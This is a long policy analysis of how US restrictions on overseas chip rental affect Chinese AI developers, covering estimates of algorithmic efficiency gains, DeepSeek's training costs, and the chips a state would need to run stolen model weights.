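If rented chips were easy to replace, cutting them off would barely slow Chinese developers. The rule restricting overseas rental, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is therefore a test of whether the compute limit is real. In early December it was too early to judge the result, because some existing operators still had until February to get permission to continue, and nobody had yet trained a flagship model entirely under the rule.

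ChinaTalk has modelled how long the rule would delay China's large clusters in reaching a given amount of computing power. Its main estimate is a delay of six months by the end of 2028. Each ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month, so a six-month delay corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute. If the Commerce Department approved most applications, the delay could be a month or two.

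A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If China loses a share *f* of its computing power, and the total would otherwise multiply by *g* each year, then

delay in years = ln[ 1 / (1 − *f*) ] / ln *g*.

Before the rule, IFP expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e in 2027, so *g* is about 1.9. If compute for frontier training were growing at the same rate, losing the rented third at once would set China back about seven and a half months. In ChinaTalk's model, a complete cut-off would set China back more than ten months. That estimate may be higher because rental was likely to grow faster than the rest of China's supply, as IFP had also forecast.

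The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model, accounting for about half the spread in its results, is how much of the rented compute the rule will reach. That depends on which arrangements the rule covers, how many licences the department grants and how many customers hide who they are. Checking customers is hard. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that CBS News and C4ADS found that RiCloud AI, a Chinese-owned company with priority access to Nvidia's chips, had agreed to lease 300 advanced servers to what CBS described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. Chinese companies are also looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, though insiders told the Wall Street Journal that this is risky and that large enough clusters will be hard to find.

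### The first effects

The clearest effects so far are on suppliers and lenders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Chip distributors have reportedly gone further than the rule requires by refusing to supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that Southeast Asia now has more computing capacity than it can use. The surplus suggests that the rule is already keeping Chinese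 customers away from working chips, and that they could return quickly if Washington granted licences.

In early November, before the rule, Oracle called off a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. Informal pressure can evidently stop some rentals too.

Tencent's Martin Lau told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that his company might reduce its long-term target for data centres. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance now plan to spend part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets on Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Tencent had meant to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia and may redirect as much as half of it. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are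 waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

Chinese AI developers will struggle to find enough Chinese chips to buy. A Maybank analyst told The Straits Times that the chipmaker SMIC is running at 98% capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. He expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to do worst in the competition for chips, since they would have to rent from their rivals.

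The most specific claims about delayed models come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date and released GLM-5.4, a new version of a smaller model, in the meantime. One person said the rental rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A person with knowledge of its operations said capacity in China couldn't make up the difference and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. That would be about six months late by Moonshot's usual schedule, since it released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July.

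These reports don't isolate the effect of the rule, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. One of the Reuters sources attributed GLM-5.5's delay partly to those defences. The rental rule is unlikely to explain the delay, since the model was due in November and was already late when the rule had been in force for a week. Distillation safeguards have slowed Moonshot as well. Kyle Chan suggested to Lin a way to distinguish the two effects. Losing access to American models' outputs should first affect the later stages of training, and so updates to existing models, while losing rented chips should show later, in the large early training runs that new flagship models need. If he is right, the rule's main effect won't be visible until well into 2027.

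The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. Yet DeepSeek is also short of chips, and since mid-November it has restricted use of its chatbot, reportedly to free computing power for training.

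### What this does to the value of theft

Smuggling and rental loosened the limit on Chinese training, but the second premise, that these workarounds leave the limit in place, looks sound for the country as a whole. Even when Chinese companies could use both workarounds, 80,000 Hours estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power as China. The premise was weaker for the richest companies. ByteDance could have trained a model of Grok 4's size on a cluster like the one reported at Aolani, without stealing anything or importing banned chips. The November rule strengthens the premise to the extent that Washington enforces it.

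Closing the rental route should also increase how much time theft saves. China's best models trail the American ones by about six and a half months, a gap that already reflects everything Chinese developers do to catch up, including distillation. If a thief could get a stolen model working within a month, theft would save about five and a half months. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, in which case theft would save eight. But much of the growth in that estimate comes from the crackdown on distillation, so only part of the extra time would be due to the chip controls.

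The rental rule probably hurts developers who train their own models more than it would hurt a state that stole one. A government would be very unlikely to run stolen American weights in a Malaysian data centre whose owner has to investigate its customers to satisfy the US Commerce Department. It would use chips inside China, which the rule affects only indirectly, by making more Chinese companies compete for them. Stopping smuggling would slow Chinese training, but it would also deprive the thief of some of the best chips in China for running the stolen model.

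## Does better algorithmic efficiency remove the compute limit?

Chinese developers who can't get enough chips can also look for ways to need fewer of them. Algorithmic efficiency improves when reaching a given capability takes less compute. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains. For example, a company that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP today, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2022, can match a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. The gains can come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

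If algorithmic efficiency improves fast enough, a chip shortage delays Chinese developers only briefly, and stealing weights saves them little time. But American developers become more efficient too, so faster improvement doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between the two countries.

### How fast efficiency improves

Analyses usually start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted equations to more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text, separating the effect of scale from that of newer methods. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8-fold, a year. They also found that growth in compute had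 improved models even more than better methods had. Their data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the figure describes the past rate rather than the present one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale, and then assumed that

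*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *S* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training FLOP, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and these gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six a year. The range runs from 1 (no gain at all) to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a rate of about four, and LLaMA 3.1 implies about twenty.

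The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten tests. For each of thirteen score levels, he found each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then drew a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

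| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equations fitted to text-prediction scores | 3× | 1.8 to 5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale, with *k* from three model families | 6× | 1 to 50× |
| Scher, measured | Lines through the cheapest models at each score | 16 to 60× | Mostly 10 to 100× |
| Scher, overall judgement | The same data and earlier studies | 20× | 2 to 200× |

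Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the 2024 study's researchers, reviews these estimates and gives an overall figure of about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly the cost of an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it, and included distilled models because followers will use whatever help they can get. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from, so it excluded models known to be distilled.

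Scher's choice makes more sense for predicting when China will match an American model, but his rate includes gains that depend on having American models to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. This was possible only because someone else had already trained the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it doesn't make new ones possible.

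Single models can also distort the result. Scher's line for one score level implies a 30,000-fold gain a year, while the line for the next level up implies only a twofold gain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold in a year, or more than 200 million-fold. More likely, xAI had trained Grok 4 inefficiently. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that Grok-3 and Meta's largest LLaMA model caused the high estimates. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the result was too high for other reasons, such as developers training newer models to do well on particular tests.

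Some of the saving in training is also lost when the model is used. Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released seven and a half months later. The newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly fortyfold reduction per year. But it costs more to run because it writes out far more reasoning before it answers. A country short of chips therefore gains less than the training figures suggest.

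The threefold figure is also uncertain. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this is false and that correcting for it could raise or lower the rate a lot. Others have also arrived at threefold or fourfold, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed fourfold in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is mostly coincidence, because some figures are about training models and others are about running them.

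For a follower catching up, the threefold estimate is probably too low, and even Scher's critic thought so. The sixtyfold estimate depends heavily on a few odd models. An estimate between sixfold and twentyfold seems reasonable, as long as the follower can still learn from the leader's models.

### Turning a shortage of compute into months

Suppose a developer has 1/*R* of the compute that an American company used for a certain model, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the model takes *g*^*t* times less compute to match. The developer can match it when *g*^*t* = *R*, which gives

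*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

IFP's estimate of the American advantage in training compute is 16-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, the wait is as follows.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to match a fixed capability |
|---|---|
| 3× | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 1.5 years |
| 16× | 1 year |
| 60× | 8 months |

Before the November rule on overseas rental, IFP expected China's stock of chips to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, that growth makes *g* 5.7 and shortens the wait from 2.5 years to about nineteen months.

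All of these figures are for matching one particular American model. By the time a follower matches it, the American company will have a better one, so the follower's lag depends on how quickly the leader's effective compute grows. If the leader's physical compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute is then ln 16 / ln 15 years behind, or about twelve months.

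IFP's own estimate, which Heffernan reports, is about thirteen months. The two estimates agree more closely than the precision of the inputs justifies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 4.1-fold a year for growth in the physical compute of notable models, which would also give thirteen months. If efficiency at the frontier improves sixfold a year rather than threefold, the estimate falls to ten months.

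On the 2025 capability scale, where *k* is 0.168, a 16-fold advantage in compute adds 0.168 × ln 16, or 0.47 points. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so this is a lead of about ten months, or between seven and twelve using the values of *k* from the separate LLaMA families. This isn't an independent check on IFP's figure, since IFP used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which applies the same method to newer data. Still, no reasonable choice of inputs turns a 16-fold advantage into a lead of several years. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, doubling the advantage to 32-fold adds only about three months.

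China's actual lag is six and a half months, about half of what these calculations give. At 15-fold annual growth, that lag corresponds to a fourfold shortage of effective compute instead of a 16-fold one. Distillation probably explains much of the difference.

The rental rule would also delay China's AI capability by less than the title of ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* suggests. Those six months refer to computing power, and methods keep improving in the meantime. Losing the rented third of its frontier compute would set China's computing power back seven and a half months, but if efficiency triples each year, the delay in capability would be less than three months.

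### Why leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper training doesn't by itself close the gap. The paper distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the developer with the largest budget.

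Suppose an American company has 16 units of compute and a Chinese one has 1. If methods become three times as efficient, the Chinese company can train models that used to take 3 units, and the American company can train models that used to take 48. The Chinese company is closer to the old 16-unit frontier, but the ratio between the two companies is still 16 to 1.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. A government that wants a model for a job with such a ceiling can often just wait. Waiting is much worse if the model's value depends on being ahead, as when one side is looking for software flaws that the other is trying to fix.

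Leaders also tend to widen the gap by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods secret. If an American company's unpublished methods effectively triple its compute, its effective advantage grows to 48-fold and its lead grows by about five months. Pilz and colleagues add that when a leader publishes a model's weights, everyone else avoids the cost of training it. If one country steals the weights instead, it alone avoids that cost.

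### Does finding better methods also take compute?

The calculations so far assume that Chinese developers improve their methods as quickly as American ones. That might be wrong if better methods depend on having many chips.

Gundlach and colleagues tested which past improvements had saved the most compute. They took a small modern language model and undid its improvements, such as newer ways of encoding word order. Together, these improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They then trained Transformers, the modern design, and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew as they used more compute.

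They extrapolated this pattern to the training runs of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On their figures, the total gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If future innovations behave the same way, a developer with 16 times as much compute would get about two and a half times as much benefit from them. Export controls would then slow China's efficiency gains as well as limit its chips.

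These results should be extrapolated to Chinese frontier models with caution. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion for every token. Chinese developers also already train at scales where they get most of the Transformer's benefit. It is unknown whether the next important method will work much better at 10²⁷ FLOP than at 10²⁵.

Barnett (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have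 enough hardware for it.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies kept secret. The compute used for a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028. That is more than the 758 that a Chinese company can rent at a single site without a licence under the November rule, but it is a small number for Alibaba or ByteDance.

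The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by how much compute they save, and a few save far more than the rest. The Transformer fits both accounts because it took little compute to discover, but most of its value appeared only when companies used it at a much larger scale. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A Chinese developer could therefore invent the next important method and fail to notice how good it is.

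Followers don't have to invent every improvement themselves, though, especially improvements in data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment that compared the benefit of replacing a 2019 model design with a recent one to the benefit of replacing a 2019 collection of web text with a carefully filtered one from 2025. The better text accounted for most of the improvement. The experiment used open collections, which anyone in China can download. If data matters this much at large scale too, a chip shortage slows efficiency gains less than the results for the Transformer suggest.

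### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence that efficiency can overcome export controls is a pair of models from DeepSeek. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length, in January 2025. The claimed training cost of under $6 million shocked investors. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

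The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covered only V3's main training run, an extra stage to handle longer texts, and final tuning. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, the model that caused the panic.

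If DeepSeek spent the same proportion on experiments as MiniMax and Z.ai, developing V3 cost four to eight times as much as the final training run, or roughly $22 million to $45 million. That is still cheap, but many people compared the cost of one Chinese training run with the entire budgets of American companies, which made the difference look far larger than it was.

Training compute is easier to compare than training cost. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. Algorithmic efficiency has historically improved threefold a year, and at that rate, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 used about that much compute and was a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the historical trend, but not by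 the enormous margin the headlines implied.

Critics of the controls took the two models as proof that China could do without many advanced chips, or even that scarcity had made its engineers more inventive. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, agrees that the shortage pushed DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot towards models that need less compute, but it says these models also benefited from capabilities extracted from American ones and from training on restricted Nvidia chips. Defenders of the controls, including Amodei, replied that V3 was roughly what one would expect from falling costs, and that American companies could use the same methods with far more chips.

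The defenders have the better case on compute. DeepSeek's V3 illustrates the access effect, since a company with modest resources surpassed a famous model less than two years later. But it doesn't show that the performance effect had stopped working for American companies. It also wasn't much of a test of the later, stricter controls, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

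R1 was the more impressive achievement because it came close to OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, within months. According to Heffernan, in February 2025 it trailed the top American model by only five points on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Epoch AI considers this easier to explain if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason worked, so other developers did not have to establish that themselves.

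### What later Chinese models have shown

The gap between American and Chinese models has not closed since R1, as it should have if efficiency were removing the compute limit. The American lead on Arena rose and fell after R1 and was 39 points by March 2026. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that hurt Chinese models, so some of that difference may come from the choice of tests. A joint American and British assessment also found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities, which might be what a government would most want from a stolen model.

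But the gap hasn't widened as much as the difference in compute would suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out sixteen months after V3 and took about three times as much training compute. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the fivefold trend for frontier models. If both sides had followed these trends and improved their methods equally, DeepSeek would have fallen almost five months further behind. Its own assessment put V4-Pro only three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. Either American training runs grew more slowly than the trend, as happened with GPT-5, or DeepSeek gained more from better methods, better data and the outputs of American models than American companies gained from their own improvements.

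Moonshot's figures suggest that better methods alone contributed modestly to K3. The company reported a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over a year, which is close to the historical rate and far below the catch-up rates of 16 or 60. Lin reports that Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denied that the gains came from distillation. If both claims are right, K3 owes much of its remaining improvement to additional compute, some of it possibly rented abroad, and the November rule makes that harder to repeat.

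### How long a stolen model stays useful

The faster algorithmic efficiency improves, the sooner a stolen model loses its value. With a 16-fold shortage of compute, a thief who would otherwise have to train its own model gets a head start of about two and a half years if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only eight months if it improves 60-fold. A company that delays the theft by six months removes a fifth of that head start at the slower rate and three-quarters at the faster rate.

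Faster efficiency gains give a thief more reason to stay inside a company's network than to take one model and leave, because the thief has to steal again to keep up.

Faster efficiency gains also reduce how much chip controls add to the value of theft. Suppose tighter controls double China's compute shortage from 16-fold to 32-fold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, this adds seven and a half months to the time a thief saves compared with training its own model. At sixfold a year it adds four and a half months, and at 60-fold only two.

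## Would a stolen model still need scarce chips to run?

A thief who takes a model's weights skips the training but still needs chips for every answer the model produces. A small intelligence team can need as few as sixteen chips, while a national service can need well over 100,000. The fourth premise, that the thief has enough chips to use the stolen model, therefore depends on the intended use.

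### What it takes to run a large model

Running a stolen model requires memory to hold the weights, more memory for each conversation, and arithmetic for each token. A hypothetical model might have a trillion weights and use 100 billion of them for each token. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, the weights would fill one terabyte. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them could hold the model with 128 gigabytes left over.

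The conversations have to fit in that spare memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the system stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token. Their size per token is

2 × layers × numbers in each layer's keys × bytes per number.

With 60 layers, 1,024 numbers and one byte per number, each token takes up about 0.12 megabytes, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 12 gigabytes. One server has room for ten such conversations, and two have room for about a hundred. Conversations of that length are now ordinary. The average input to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on its new Huawei system is about 98,000 tokens, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. Some recent designs compress the stored results to fit many more conversations into the same memory.

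Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ in this example. If 100,000 H100e work at 10% of their peak 8-bit speed, they produce

(100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 10⁸ tokens a second.

That is enough for two million simultaneous streams of text at 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than people read. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million streams.

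Memory bandwidth is the main reason for assuming only 10%. At each step, the chips generate one more token for every conversation, and to do so they must read the weights and the stored results again. ChinaTalk gives the memory bandwidth of the best Hopper chips as 4.8 terabytes a second. A hundred conversations together use nearly all the experts, so two servers would read about 2.2 terabytes per step. Their combined bandwidth of 77 terabytes a second allows at most 35 steps a second, so they would produce about 3,500 tokens a second while using only 2% of their peak arithmetic speed.

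Operators get more output from each chip by spreading the model over more chips, so that each reading of the weights serves more conversations. DeepSeek raised the output of each Huawei Ascend 950DT from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, partly by using groups of 64 chips instead of 32, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The chip's peak 8-bit speed is about 1,034 trillion operations a second. At 6,800 tokens a second, DeepSeek is getting more than 10% of that peak if V4.1 Flash activates more than about 8 billion weights per token, which it probably does.

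In ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimates Chinese demand using a much lower rate, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. That is about 220 tokens a second per H100e, or 22 million a second for 100,000 H100e. Long conversations, quiet hours and poorly tuned software could bring a real service down to that level. A reasonable range for a large model is therefore 220 to 1,000 tokens a second per H100e.

Headline token counts can't be converted into chips this way, because most of them include input. Chips read a prompt's tokens in parallel, which is faster than writing an answer one token at a time. The same Ascend chip that writes 6,800 tokens a second can read 26,030. *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) reports that the official count for China was more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. At Corvino's rate, that many tokens would take over 7 million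 H100e, more than China has. Much of the total must therefore be input, text the system had already stored, or tokens handled by small models.

### Does inference make weights less valuable?

Toby Ord doubts the value of stealing weights because of reasoning models, which give better answers when they generate more text first. He considered a case in which training runs stop growing at about GPT-4's size while the compute used for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would then avoid only a training run of about that size and would still need the compute for all the extra reasoning. A given stock of chips could also do only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

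His appendix makes the comparison in a formula, which with the usual coefficients becomes

total compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens + 2 × weights × tokens processed in use,

plus the later stages of training. Running a model therefore overtakes its main training run once it has processed three times as many tokens as its developer trained it on. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 33 trillion training tokens, the threshold is about 100 trillion. TecnoAndroid puts the traffic on DeepSeek's production clusters at 155 trillion tokens a day. Even if stored input makes most of that traffic cheap, a service of that size would soon spend more on running V4-Pro than on its main training run. The two servers in the example would take about 900 years to get there.

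Ord claims only that running costs would dominate if the thief used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models. He also points out that someone with a single question could let a model write trillions of tokens before the cost rivalled that of training. His argument therefore hardly applies to a thief who just wants a few hard problems solved.

Training runs have grown well beyond GPT-4's, so the weights of a recent frontier model save a thief far more than Ord supposed. The cost of each token has risen too, though not for every new model. Moonshot's K3 activates more than three times as many weights per token as K2, and The Business Times reports that Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4. But Z.ai claims that a new design lets the smaller model match others with two to three trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is much cheaper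 to run than V4-Pro.

Ord also considers the possibility that developers use the extra inference during training. A model reasons at length, and the developer then trains it, or a successor, to reach the same answers with less reasoning. He doesn't apply this to theft, but it suggests that stealing weights is worth more, because the thief benefits from all that reasoning without repeating the computation. The large reinforcement learning stages of recent models partly work this way.

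A thief short of chips can also use less reasoning per task and accept worse answers. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training. Cutting reasoning to a tenth of the usual amount would therefore make the stolen model perform roughly like one pre-trained with a fifth of the compute. The loss would be larger in mathematics and programming, where long reasoning helps most. The stolen model might still be better than any the thief could train itself.

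### Why Chinese companies ration their models

Chinese developers have struggled to serve their customers since at least mid-2025. Moonshot admitted on X that Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. The Indian business newspaper Mint concluded at the time that a lack of chips for inference, more than for training, was holding back the Chinese industry. The US had cut off sales of the H20 chip to China that April.

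Zhipu (Z.ai) has had the best-documented shortage. After releasing GLM-4.7 in December 2025, it capped daily sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of the previous number, according to an Asia Society article that argues for tighter controls. When GLM-5 followed in February, Zhipu gave it first to its highest-paying customers, slowed the service for the middle tier at busy times and made the cheapest tier wait. UDN's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案* reports that the company apologised and offered refunds, and that it had raised prices by 30% in China and more than 100% abroad.

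Chinese chips have since eased Zhipu's problem. The company reopened subscriptions on 31 July after expanding its data centres, including a one-gigawatt project that uses only Chinese chips, according to *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (吕, 2026). TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reports that the company was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips in August. But by September the middle subscription tier cost 538 yuan ($79) a month, up from 149 yuan in the previous version, according to Ma.

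Moonshot had a similar problem in July 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) adds that many users found the model noticeably slower than the best American ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that Moonshot would have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of people.

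In the latest case, DeepSeek put daily limits on its free chatbot in mid-November, and some people reached them in less than two hours. It also cut the longest single input to about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Long conversations that had been inactive for a few days stopped working. Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) reports that the company's status page had recorded at least five disruptions since the start of October, including one that lasted five hours.

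All three companies could run their models, but not for everyone who wanted to use them. Use of V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had grown from 15.8 trillion tokens a week to 59.2 trillion in two months. DeepSeek also has no paid plan for its chatbot users, so the limits partly reflect its choice to put other work first. These cases are good evidence that a Chinese company offering a stolen model to the public would run short of chips. They provide little evidence about whether a ministry could find a few hundred chips for its own use.

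### Can Huawei's chips run an American model?

Any chip with enough memory can hold a model's weights, which are only numbers, but the code that runs the model is harder to move. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, don't run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so engineers have to rewrite and tune the most demanding parts. A thief could avoid much of that work by using Nvidia chips already in China, such as the country's large stock of H20s. But a model that its American developer ran on Google's own processors would need new code even to run on Nvidia chips.

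Most published estimates of the time and money needed to switch to Ascend are for training. James Wang, who develops models at a research institute in Shanghai, expected his team's work to take at least 50% more of both, according to VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển, ngành AI Trung Quốc vẫn khó rời Nvidia*. An engineer in Beijing estimated that training a familiar open model such as DeepSeek's on Ascend would take two or three people an extra month, and that a new one such as K3 would take about ten people more than six extra months. Switching chips is generally easier for running a finished model than for training one, and developers have already adapted both DeepSeek-V4 and K3 to Chinese chips. Six months is therefore probably near the upper end of the time needed to adapt a stolen model, and a government could assign far more than ten engineers to the work.

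On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published about two hours of data from its live service on the Ascend 950DT. The table compares each chip with an Nvidia Blackwell chip, using figures from Lianhe Zaobao, TecnoAndroid and UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 17% of Blackwell's | 100% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
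| Input tokens read per second | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $17.60 | $47.50 |

The Ascend has only 17% of the Blackwell's arithmetic speed but earns 37% as much per hour, because generating text depends heavily on memory, and the Ascend's memory is half as fast as the Blackwell's. Counting Huawei's newest chips in H100e therefore understates their value to a thief, perhaps by half. The roughly 320,000 that Huawei will make in 2026 will add much more to China's supply for running models than for training them.

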